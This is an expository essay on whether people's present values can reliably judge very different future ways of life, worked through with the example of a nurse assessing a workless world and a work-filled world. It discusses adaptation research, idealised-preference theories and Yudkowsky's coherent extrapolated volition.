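# Whether present values can reliably judge very different future circumstances

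## The question, and what would count as judging well

People regularly judge ways of living they have never tried. A healthy person forms a view of how bad life in a wheelchair would be, and a voter decides whether a society with far less work would be better. In such cases, people apply values they formed under their own conditions to very different conditions. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have asked how far to trust these judgements.

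Suppose a nurse works 45 hours a week, about two fifths of her waking life if she sleeps eight hours a night. Someone asks her to judge two worlds. In World A, nobody needs to work. In World B, people work for most of their waking hours and say they like it. She quickly answers that A sounds empty, B sounds like servitude, and she would rather keep what she has.

World A takes away less than she may think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* points out that not all work is employment, which is the sale of one's labour to somebody else, usually for money. World A ends the need for employment, but people there may still nurse the sick or rebuild old engines, and they can stop when they like. World B's inhabitants say they like it, but she has no other evidence that they do, and how much their word settles is part of the problem. Both worlds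 resemble futures already described in print. The economist Robin Hanson has described a hard-working society of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about a future in which human work is no longer necessary.

The nurse today is a *present judge*, a person who evaluates a future state with the values they hold now. A *later judge* is a person whose values come from having lived in that future state. If the nurse moved to World B and stayed for twenty years, she would become a later judge and might disagree with her original answer.

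### Four ways her verdict can fail

Her picture of the life may be wrong. Perhaps she imagines World A as the sixth week of sick leave, because that is the only long stretch without work she has known, and World B as a double shift that never ends. Health research gives some reason to suspect such pictures. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, review studies in which people with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect theirs would be with the same condition. They argue that healthy people get this wrong partly because they don't allow enough for getting used to things. Illness is an imperfect parallel for World A, since it takes abilities away whereas World A gives people time, but a judge who forgets about adaptation could make the same mistake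 in either case. The mistake is also hard to correct by explaining it. Loewenstein and Ubel remark that nobody had yet found a way to make a person without a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties) appreciate what it is like to have one, especially after years of adjustment.

But if her picture is accurate and she still says World A is empty, because work is what makes a life worth living, she may be mistaking a means for an end. A thing has *final value* for people who want it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* for people who want it for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out a simple way to tell the two apart, which is to keep asking what is good about the thing until the answer no longer refers to something further. The nurse might answer that the job pays the rent, that she is skilled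 at it and getting better, that patients recover, that she likes the people on her ward, and that strangers respect what she does.

In World A, rent is no longer a reason to work. Everything else on her list matches what the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, take to be the main non-monetary goods of work: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They argue that people look for these goods in their jobs because most adults have to work long hours and have little time to find them elsewhere. They concede that it would matter less whether jobs supplied these goods if people worked much shorter hours or had a basic income. If they are right, the nurse's belief that life without work is empty may be due in good part to her long working hours.

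The nurse's verdict on World A need not be only about her timetable. Gheaus and Herzog argue that a person can have one of the goods of work without the others (a lonely gravedigger makes a contribution without enjoying company, recognition or any sense of excellence), so she can consider each good separately. People can master the violin without a wage, and friends can build a boat together without an employer. Contribution is harder to preserve. If nobody has to work because abundance already meets every need, then patients do not need her, and no amount of free time will restore the experience of being needed. Her verdict could therefore be partly sound and partly mistaken.

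*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 2012, dating from 1983) distinguishes the contrast between final and instrumental goods from the contrast between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which owe it to their relations with other things. One of Korsgaard's examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. People can value it for its own sake, but they do so because of the part it plays in their lives. Nursing may be similar. The nurse may value it as an end without error, even though its value depends on there being sick people to look after. So after she has sorted her means from her ends, she still has to ask which of her ends make sense only where she lives now.

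Scarcity is the obvious condition to check. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined nature supplying everyone with whatever they could want, without care or labour. He thought that public usefulness was the only origin of justice, which implies that property rules would have no purpose in such a place. The nurse's dislike of idlers might likewise lose its purpose in World A. On a short-staffed ward, a colleague who could help but doesn't leaves a shift for somebody else to cover. World A has no uncovered shifts, but she may go on disapproving of idle people there long after the reason for it has gone.

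Her verdict may also reflect how her own society ranks people. Gheaus and Herzog write that paid employment now offers most people by far the most opportunities for recognition, and they cite the oral historian Studs Terkel on the janitor who becomes a "building engineer". Someone used to that ranking may assume that a person without a job has no standing, and that the people working long hours in World B are at the bottom. Social pressure may also affect the verdict more directly. *Choices*, the chapter of Hanson's book that asks whether the em world would be good, cites a survey in which people evaluated possible futures for the year 2050. They cared most about how warm and moral future people would be, and rather little about wealth, disease or freedom. Hanson's explanation is that people talk about the far future in the abstract partly to make a good impression, and that we show respect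 for our norms by dwelling on whether future people follow them. The survey does not establish that motive, but if he is right, some of what the nurse says about World B is meant to show the people around her that she respects their shared norms.

Finally, living in either world would change what she wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework in which a person's preferences depend on her surroundings, what she finds easy to do and her past behaviour, and in turn influence how she behaves. After some years in World B the nurse would have the skills, friends and habits of someone who works all day, and on this account her tastes would tend to follow. That need not involve a mistake, just as neither the connoisseur nor the novice is mistaken in an example from Loewenstein and Ubel. Their wine connoisseur gets less pleasure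 than a novice from an ordinary glass, and more only from very fine bottles, yet they suspect that most connoisseurs would refuse to become novices again.

More information would correct a misprediction, but it would not tell the nurse whether to judge World B by the values she arrives with or by those she would have after twenty years there. It might help her to ask how the change in values comes about, since people also have preferences about that. Franklin and colleagues distinguish learning, which most people accept, from manipulation, which they do not. She has grounds to discount what the inhabitants of World B say if someone trained them from childhood to want nothing except work, but much less reason to do so if they tried shorter hours for a decade and returned to longer ones.

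### What a reliable verdict would match

A judge is reliable if her verdicts usually match what they are supposed to match. One correct verdict proves little, since the nurse could reject World B because of a silly picture and happen to be right. There are three serious candidates for what the verdicts should match.

One standard is **the nurse's own values, once informed**. Her verdict passes if she would still give it after learning what the life is like and separating her means from her ends. Loewenstein and Ubel recommend something close to this for public policy. They criticise relying on either unaided choices or measured happiness, and would rather people chose after learning, in a form that convinces them, how a condition feels to those who live with it. Philosophers have a more ambitious version based on idealised preferences, which are what a person would want after specified improvements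 such as full information. Somebody has to choose the improvements, and Franklin and colleagues observe that the usual list (calm reflection, plenty of time, no pressure) already reflects a preference about preferences. The standard also relies on the nurse's own values, so it gives no grounds for criticising them if they are parochial but well informed.

**The verdict of those who live there** is another candidate. By this standard, the nurse's judgement passes if later judges agree with it. They know the life and she does not, which is a strong reason to defer to them, but they may have adjusted their wishes to fit what is available. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, expects that most ems would think it good to be an em. A reader can take this as evidence in favour of that world or as a sign that ems have adapted their wishes to it. People who live in a condition also do not always agree about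 it, and even one person can give conflicting answers. Loewenstein and Ubel asked colostomy patients, whose moods resembled those of people without colostomies, to imagine that they had ten years left. The median patient would have given up 18 months of that time to live the rest with normal bowel function. Anyone who wants to defer to those patients has to choose between their mood and the trade they would make, and the same choice will arise with the contented workers of World B.

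The choice of whose verdict to count has practical consequences. When Loewenstein and Ubel were writing, British decisions about paying for new drugs drew on how much money or time members of the public said they would give up to be rid of an illness. Most of those people would have been present judges of the illness.

The remaining candidate is **a truth about value independent of both**. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, contrasts subjectivism, which identifies good ends by a psychological state such as pleasure or desire, with objectivism, on which goodness is a property of the end itself, and then discusses a "rationalist" alternative to both. If objectivism is true, the nurse and the whole population of World B could agree and still be wrong. Korsgaard's example of an objectivist is G. E. Moore, who tried to find out what is good by imagining things existing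 in complete isolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Others deny that there is any such property. Hobbes held that a thing's goodness consists in someone's desire for it, and Hume that we project our sentiments onto the things we praise. If they are right, there is no independent truth to judge against. Even if they are wrong, the standard is hard to use, because nobody can check a judge's reliability against the right answer without relying on judgements like hers.

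The three standards can yield different results in the nurse's case. Suppose she reads every honest account of World B but does not move there, since a long stay would turn her into a later judge. She learns that its people are healthy and cheerful, but still rejects it because she wants her evenings with her daughter. Her verdict matches her informed values and contradicts that of the inhabitants, who do not miss their evenings. Whether it matches an independent truth depends on whether family affection is good in itself or only because of the pleasure it gives.

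Her rejection of World A might turn out quite differently. Suppose she rejected it because she believed people there are bored and lonely, and they are not. Once she learns this, she withdraws the objection, so her original verdict fails by both her own informed values and the inhabitants' verdict. It could still be true. An objectivist who holds that being of use to others is good in itself, and who thinks World A has no room for it, would say she was right the first time, but for a poor reason. Or suppose that, after a run of night shifts, she approves of a version of World A in which everyone spends the day in drugged contentment. She knows exactly what it is like and the inhabitants agree with her, but Moore would say they are all mistaken.

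Different kinds of evidence bear on the different failures. Forecasting experiments and studies comparing patients with healthy people bear mainly on misprediction, but patients' values may have changed along with their circumstances, so a gap between the two groups does not by itself distinguish misprediction from a change in values. Philosophical argument and thought experiments are better for telling ends from means, because we can imagine a job without its wage or rank while keeping everything else the same. We can then check the conclusions against field evidence on how people approach work when they no longer need the money. History bears on the influence of scarcity and rank because it shows what people came to admire after those conditions changed. It is also the main source on changes in values that took generations. Researchers use extrapolation methods to try to predict such changes,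 and formal models to study how someone who expects her values to change should choose. Only argument bears directly on an independent truth about value, and the people making the arguments are also present judges.

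## Idealised preferences: correcting present values by argument

One standard for the nurse's verdict was her own informed values. Many philosophers think that what she would want after certain improvements to her knowledge and reasoning determines what is good for her, rather than merely indicating it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith calls this view *idealising subjectivism*. He defines it as the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would have favourable attitudes towards it after some procedure of idealisation.

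The "because" separates this view from a belief in independent value. Someone who believes in independent value could agree that a fully informed nurse would want what is good, much as a working thermometer shows the right temperature. An idealising subjectivist thinks that a thing is good for her because she would want it if fully informed. Her informed verdict on World A then has no independent value to match, so much depends on which improvements the idealisation includes.

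Present preferences seem to need some improvement, because people often want things that do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it.

### Four improved judges

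John Stuart Mill wanted to rank pleasures by quality as well as amount, and he proposed that people who know both pleasures should judge between them. If they prefer one even though it brings more discontent, and would not trade it for any quantity of the other, it ranks higher. Sobel's more general statement of the root idea is that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her, whatever else is true of it.

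For World A, Mill's judges would be people who have lived both with a job and with no need of one. But Mill had to explain why some people who know the supposedly better life give it up. He replied that people easily lose the capacity for higher pleasures when their occupations do not exercise it. They lose their intellectual tastes because they lack time for them, and then settle for what they can still enjoy. So he counted only judges who remain equally able to enjoy both higher and lower pleasures.

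This gives a reason to discount a later judge in World B who says she does not miss music, if twenty years of long days have left her unable to follow a string quartet. But an admirer of World B can likewise dismiss what the people of World A say about hard work, on the grounds that they have lost their capacity for it. Somebody has to decide which lost capacities disqualify a judge, and experience of both lives does not settle that.

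Richard Brandt replaced the experienced judges with the person herself. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", or "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly and sees which desires remain, without being told what is worth wanting. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. According to Velleman, Brandt believed that the answer would settle what to desire, choose and pursue.

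The nurse could try this on her horror of idleness. Suppose she got it from a father who called everyone out of work a scrounger. If the horror fades once she has dwelt on who lost their jobs in her town and why, it was irrational in Brandt's sense. If she still feels it after considering all the facts, Brandt has no further objection to it.

Asking what the improved nurse wants for herself can go wrong, because improving her also changes her needs. A nurse who already knows everything about World A has no wish to read about it or spend a trial month there, although the actual nurse might gain from both. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Peter Railton tried to avoid it by turning the improved person into an adviser. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines an actual individual, A, with unlimited powers of thought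 and imagination and full information about his own psychology, circumstances and history, and calls this improved version A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, notes that on this account a person's good consists in natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The nurse and everyone she knows may therefore be wrong about what her adviser would want for her.

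Michael Smith put more weight on reasoning. Smith (1989) proposed a dispositional theory of rightness, in which an act's rightness depends on how people would be disposed to respond to it under suitable conditions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Full rationality includes having true beliefs and deliberating well, which partly means making one's desires more coherent and unified. The nurse says that a life without a job is empty, yet she thinks her retired mother's life is full. Facts about World A will not remove that tension. If she were fully rational in Smith's sense, she would have to find a difference between the two cases or give up one of the judgements.

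Smith also expected fully rational people to converge on what to want in given circumstances, but Railton's account does not require this. If Smith is right, the nurse and a contented inhabitant of World B disagree only because at least one of them has reasoned badly or lacks information. If he is wrong, each may have her own adviser, and the two advisers may still disagree when both have full information.

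### The nurse and her adviser

Railton's account makes it easiest to follow her verdict on World A. At first she says that World A sounds empty and that she would rather keep what she has.

The adviser begins with the facts about World A. Suppose people there have a bad first year and then fill their days. Some still nurse, others build boats, and most see more of their friends than the nurse sees of hers. "Empty" fairly described the sixth week of her sick leave, but it does not describe World A, so the adviser drops it. So far only a belief has changed, and the nurse still wants the same things.

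The adviser also has full information about the nurse. She knows that the nurse was miserable on sick leave mainly because all her friends were at work, which would not be so in World A. She also knows how long the nurse takes to settle into anything new. She can therefore use the general fact that most people in World A are content to forecast how the nurse herself would fare there. If the nurse belongs to the minority who never settle, the nurse's original verdict was right for her, although she did not have this reason for it.

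Suppose the adviser would settle on an answer. Railton also requires that she make no errors about means, so she drops the nurse's assumption that skill, company and respect depend on having a job. That leaves the nurse's wish to be of use to people who need her.

More facts may not help with the wish to be needed, because the adviser already has everything vividly in mind. The wish might fade when she sees that nobody in World A is suffering for lack of a nurse, as a firefighter might be glad of a year without fires, and the verdict would then reverse. If the wish stays, the nurse is left with the narrower complaint that World A lacks one thing she cares about. Railton offers no rule for choosing between these outcomes, and nobody can look up which one her psychology would produce.

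Finally, the adviser has to say what the nurse should want. The adviser's unlimited powers of thought may have made both violin practice and ward rounds tedious to her, but the nurse does not have those powers. The nurse also has rent to pay and a daughter to raise, and she cannot move to World A. The adviser might well want her to go on wanting her job for its own sake, since that would make her happier during the 45 hours a week she spends at work.

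So the nurse's attachment to her job can pass Railton's test while her opinion of World A fails it, because the test concerns what it is good for her to want in her present circumstances. Judging World A itself requires asking what the adviser would want for a nurse who lived there, and the answer may again depend on whether she has just arrived or has been there for twenty years.

### Correcting means and changing ends

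The adviser corrected the nurse's beliefs about her situation and her choice of means, and may also have changed what the nurse wants for its own sake. Two of Carlsmith's cases show how these two kinds of change differ.

Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Nothing he wants for its own sake would have to change. He wanted a conscious animal to be happy, and taking Doggo to the park does not achieve that.

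Betty feels passionately about a cause. If she knew that her feelings came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and to fit in with her peers, she would reject them, because she does not want feelings with that origin. Her beliefs about the cause itself may still all be correct.

Betty's kind of correction works only on someone who minds how she acquired a value. Suppose the nurse learns that she came to despise idleness because her ward praises people who stay late. She may drop the attitude in embarrassment, or she may reply that she also came to love her home town and her profession by accident and won't give up either. Alfred can't dismiss his correction in this way, because if he goes on taking Doggo to the park to make a puppy happy, he is failing by his own standards. The nurse's case raises the further problem of whether an idealised version of her would keep her wish for status.

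Carlsmith lists eight such cases, and he thinks Alfred's is basically the only one straightforwardly about means. In another, Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she did not want this. Both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why the desire about desires should automatically win, though most people would side with it. He suspects that idealising subjectivism appeals to people partly because they mistake it for the familiar practice of correcting errors about means.

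He compares people with a machine to show why the difference matters for reliability. If a robot's single goal, making paperclips, sat in a known place in its program, engineers could make the robot far more knowledgeable and check that the goal was still there. People have no such place for their goals. The nurse's beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together, and on this view her values just are whatever emerges from the idealisation. Nobody can therefore hold her values fixed while improving the rest of her, or compare the adviser's ends with a separate record of them to see whether the process has damaged them.

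### Why improve the judge at all?

If the nurse's wanting something makes it good for her, it is not obvious why her present wants are not enough. Enoch (2005) presses this point in *Why idealize?* with the example of a watch, which Sobel quotes. People charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, improving a judge makes obvious sense if there is an independent truth for her to track, but subjectivists deny that there is one.

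Sobel reviews the answers Enoch considers on the subjectivist's behalf. One is that idealised desires fit our convictions about what is good for people much better than actual desires do. Enoch replies that many theories could be made to fit, and that a theory needs some further reason in its favour. Another answer, from the philosopher David Lewis, appeals to ordinary practice. People who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the result more. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to get right. Lillehammer, in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, likewise argues that common-sense ethics is committed to a normative reality that does not depend on anyone's responses.

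A subjectivist can accept this and propose to revise common sense. Enoch allows that his argument does little harm to such a theory. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, several of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel replies that the improved judge does track something, namely what the option would be like. He models this on a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, varies the order and makes sure she is equally hungry each time. He needs no view about which flavour she ought to like, because he is only making sure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste. A desire that depends on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. On this reasoning, the nurse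 who turned down World A because of her sick leave had not yet judged World A itself.

This seems right, and it is enough to justify the adviser's early corrections, but it gives less support to the rest of what idealisers want. A more accurate forecast of life in World A is no reason to make the nurse's desires more coherent, or to remove her contempt for idlers because of where it came from. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot promise an accurate forecast. He also concedes that subjectivism is far more contentious outside matters of taste, though he notes that Enoch's challenge was supposed to work even if subjectivism is true.

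Enoch and Sobel also disagree about alienation. Railton was motivated by the thought that a person's good must be able to engage her, and Enoch takes this to favour her actual desires. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream merely because she hasn't yet found out that she would like it, and that travellers happily ask locals where to eat. People do feel alienated from some of their actual desires. The nurse might feel closer to the wishes she would have after a good month in World A than to her present urge to volunteer for every extra shift. It is much less clear that she would feel close to the wishes of a being with unlimited powers of thought.

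Enoch was not persuaded. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again objects that these philosophers privilege some of our responses over others. Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders alike have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that the core of subjectivism does require idealising our attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The nurse's case shows why it helps to keep these roles separate. Informing her about World A is a different task from working out what she values, given that she praises idleness on holiday and condemns it on Monday, and a good argument for one may not support the other.

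If Enoch is right, the nurse's informed values are an unstable standard, because either her adviser deserves trust for being better at detecting an independent truth, or the nurse's present wants have as much authority as the adviser's. Sobel's reply answers this objection where the nurse's present wants rest on mistakes about what the life is like.

### Lives that exclude one another

Sobel's defence depends on a perfect forecast, and he had earlier argued that nobody could have one for every option. In the 1990s, he and Connie Rosati were among several philosophers who attacked full-information accounts on this ground. Sobel's example is first kisses. An adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have had must know what each would be like. But after a few, she is no longer someone who has never been kissed, so she cannot have the experience she is supposed to assess.

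Worlds A and B raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A tenth year of leisure is a different experience for a woman who has never had a job than for one who came to leisure after thirty years of double shifts. An adviser who has lived the second life cannot also experience the first as someone who has never worked. She could live both if her memory were wiped in between, but she would then remember only the later one.

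Rosati (1995) groups the theories of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton as "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She notes that they appear to solve the problem of comparing lives that have no common measure, even if nobody could use them when making a choice. But how a life seems depends on the character of the person living it. Someone must be ambitious to feel what a promotion means in World B, and easy-going to feel the pleasure of a free Tuesday in World A. Few people in either world would share the character of an adviser with both temperaments, and it is hard to see why her preference should settle the matter for people in either world.

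The objection is weak when the two lives being compared are similar. A nurse thinking of cutting her week from 45 hours to 36 can ask colleagues who have done it and remember her own quiet months. The objection gets stronger as the lives differ more, and she most needs help judging lives that are very different.

One response is to require less of the adviser. Sobel notes that Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, and that Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs. A real person might come close to meeting Williams's standard. But the nurse could have no false beliefs about World B and still have no idea what living there is like, especially if it is a *transformative experience*, one that teaches her what she could not have known beforehand and changes what she values. Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being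 available, but admitted that serious criticisms of them remained.

### Galaxy Joe

Even if full acquaintance were possible, Carlsmith doubts that we would recognise the person who had it. He thinks "full information" would take a mind more like a god's, whereas writers on idealisation tend to treat it as something an ordinary person could have after a little more reading and travel. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe.

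Galaxy Joe, an idealised version of Joe, shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world. It is full of complex patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something that galaxy Joe cannot explain. He says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. The alternative is a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but it is still not clear that he is making a mistake now if he picks the puppies.

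A defender could say that the case seems troubling only because we are ignorant, just as a child might be baffled by an adult's love of poetry. But the child has some evidence that adults understand what children like and have found something more. Joe knows only that some process would make him prefer the lights, and many processes could make him prefer many things. Carlsmith also observes that nobody deciding whether to put down a dog would consult a version of the dog with a much larger mind.

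We therefore need a way to tell learning from tampering. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She could see this as brainwashing, but after reading the book she would say it had shown her a more compelling way of life. She could also take that view before reading it. For the nurse, the book might be a memoir from World B that makes most of its readers long to work sixteen hours a day.

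One proposed test treats a change of mind as suspect if the same method would have worked for any message. It rules out hypnosis but not a memoir, which persuades people by its content. The test may also rule out too much, since people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and the test would treat that attachment as suspect.

The facts alone do not seem to determine the right procedure. They do not settle how much weight to give a neat principle against a strong intuition, or why calm judgement should count for more than heated judgement. Carlsmith therefore considers letting the person's present attitudes decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for working out what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be, partly takes this route. But the nurse may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about World A. And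 if her present view of good reflection settles everything else, she cannot find out whether that view is mistaken.

Using a person's idealised attitudes to choose the idealisation procedure is circular, because it takes a procedure to produce those attitudes. The resulting attitudes might endorse the procedure, but a bad procedure could easily achieve that too. As Carlsmith points out, someone who could brainwash him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding more checks does not solve the problem either. If ten copies of him thought for a thousand years and approved every step, he would still ask why there were not a hundred copies thinking for a billion years.

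Different procedures may also give different results. A nurse who reads the writings of World A for a year and then those of World B for a year may end up with different preferences than if she had read them in the reverse order. Carlsmith accepts that the many possible versions of a person might converge, but he sees no guarantee that they will. He also thinks partial agreement would have some value, since practically none of his plausible idealised selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks.

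That suggests a modest use for idealisation. If the nurse withdraws the word "empty" under every reasonable procedure, the word was a mistake. If some of her advisers still care about being needed and others do not, informed reflection does not settle that part of her verdict, and it means little to call that part reliable or unreliable by this standard.

### Small steps, and a decision

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that people need not choose the whole procedure in advance. They could take small steps, deciding on each one after taking the last. The nurse might begin with a month off while she is healthy. Once rested, she would decide whom to talk to and what to read, and once better informed, she would decide what to do after that. She would never have to defer to a being she cannot understand. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable version of oneself to defer to,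 including on how to continue idealising.

The commenter argued that asking what an improved self would think is a useful rule of thumb but does not work as a definition of the good. On this view, it helps most when people are too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another to think well. Its value drops quickly once they have fixed the most obvious problems, and they again face the hard choices between kinds of idealisation. Early steps can also favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others. For example, starting with a month off would favour the nurse's desire for free time.

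Another weakness is that step-by-step approval protects the nurse against sudden tampering but not against slow drift. She could approve one extra hour of work a week, find after a year that she likes it, approve another, and eventually be living in World B. Each version of her would have endorsed the next, but the first might still be appalled by the last. Protecting her against drift would require her earlier self to keep some right to object to where the steps are leading.

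Carlsmith concludes that the matter is partly for the person to decide. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend does not have to accept that self's authority. What the friend would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to choose how to respond to it. Similarly, the nurse can take advice from her possible advisers without accepting their authority, trust the more familiar ones further, and stop deferring when she no longer understands them.

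The nurse could still be wrong about means and about what World A is like. But her choice about the wish to be needed would partly settle what her values are, so there would be no earlier fact for that choice to match. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. This gap matters because making an arbitrary choice would give the nurse little reason to trust her verdict on World A.

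### What argument can establish

Argument is better at finding faults in a verdict than at showing that it is correct. The nurse doesn't need superhuman knowledge to discover that boredom was her whole objection to World A, or to notice that what she says about people without jobs conflicts with what she says about her mother. But a verdict that passes every such check may still depend on a mistake that nobody has thought to look for, or on the order in which she considered things.

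There is a case for reflecting on one's values, whichever theory of value is true. In an exchange under his essay, Carlsmith explains why he used to think so. If there is an independent truth about value and idealised attitudes always converge on it, idealising finds it. If they sometimes fail to, idealising is still the best attempt a person can make. If idealised attitudes themselves determine value, they cannot be wrong. He has since become more sceptical, because the argument assumes that "do your idealisation procedure" describes one definite thing. The argument still supports the modest steps that nearly every procedure would include, such as getting the facts about World A right before judging it.

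In practice, though, the nurse cannot consult her adviser. She can only use her present imagination to predict what she would want if she were fully informed. The healthy people whom Loewenstein and Ubel describe were in a similar position when they imagined being ill. She can use argument to work out which prediction matters, for instance whether she would still mind not being needed after some years in World A. But she needs evidence of how well people foresee such changes in themselves to know how far to trust her prediction.

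## Extrapolation: predicting what people would come to value

The nurse has no adviser to consult, so she has to predict what a better-informed version of herself would want. *Value extrapolation* means inferring from people's present values what they would value after learning more, thinking longer or living in different conditions. Much of the writing on it comes from AI research. A powerful machine might act on human wishes in situations nobody considered when forming them, so its designers would need a way to extend those wishes to new situations.

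### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, since he wanted whichever box held the diamond. A friend who knows where the diamond is and still hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

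The adjustment is so small that people say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they have imagined a better-informed Fred. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what a superintelligent machine should be built to do. He would need years of education to answer, which might turn him into any of several different people, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to fill a solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system is.

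Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should start from the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, which he defined by a string of conditions. Four of them improve the people whose wishes count:

- They "knew more", as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They "thought faster", which Yudkowsky stretches to cover thinking better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.
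- They were "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.
- They "had grown up farther together". People form values by living and arguing with one another, so the forecast should not be of what each would become alone in a padded cell.

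Other conditions deal with disagreement. The machine should act where the extrapolation converges, and keep options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made. It should also look for wishes that cohere, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from a majority vote. A weak and confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%.

The remaining conditions apply the procedure to itself. The machine should extrapolate people as they would wish, counting only the desires they would want it to count. If the nurse would rather her envy of senior colleagues did not affect her verdict on World A, the machine ignores it. It should also interpret the result as people would wish, which allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

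Yudkowsky does not explain how a machine could do any of this. He calls the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "something complicated", and notes that calling a process extrapolation does not make it extrapolation. Someone could give the same name to a process that reads the waving of a potted plant's leaves instead of Fred's brain.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures, which he admits are ad hoc, of how an extrapolation can become untrustworthy. Two of them are *spread*, which is unpredictability, and *muddle*, which is self-contradiction. The nurse's wish to be needed shows spread because nobody can tell whether she would keep it if she were fully informed. Yudkowsky's example of muddle is a person who would not want a banana if she had one, but would complain indignantly if she did not. The nurse is muddled about leisure if she would miss the ward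 in World A but long for World A while working on the ward.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Three possible verdicts on World A show how much distance can vary.

The judgment "World A is not empty, because people there have full days" is at a short distance, since the nurse would readily agree with it once somebody explained how those people spend their time.

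"Nobody in World A owes anyone a day's work, and I was wrong to despise its idlers" is at medium distance from her present views. She would probably reject it if she heard it today, but after a few years of reading and argument she might find it obvious.

If her extrapolated self had changed a great deal, she would not know how to react to its verdict. Suppose it approves of World A because of something people there take up after three hundred years, which sounds to her like neither work nor play nor rest. She doesn't understand it well enough to be shocked. Joe would have similar trouble understanding Galaxy Joe's patterns of light.

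These distances depend on who is judging. A monk or an heiress might accept the medium verdict at once.

Yudkowsky wanted distant selves to have much more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. A command steers everyone into one narrow future and does great harm if the forecast is wrong, whereas a prohibition on one narrow danger leaves almost every other future open, including those in which people discover the mistake. If the nurse's distant self warned against letting the last nursing school close, people today could easily heed the warning, but reorganising everyone's life around the nameless activity would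 be far more disruptive.

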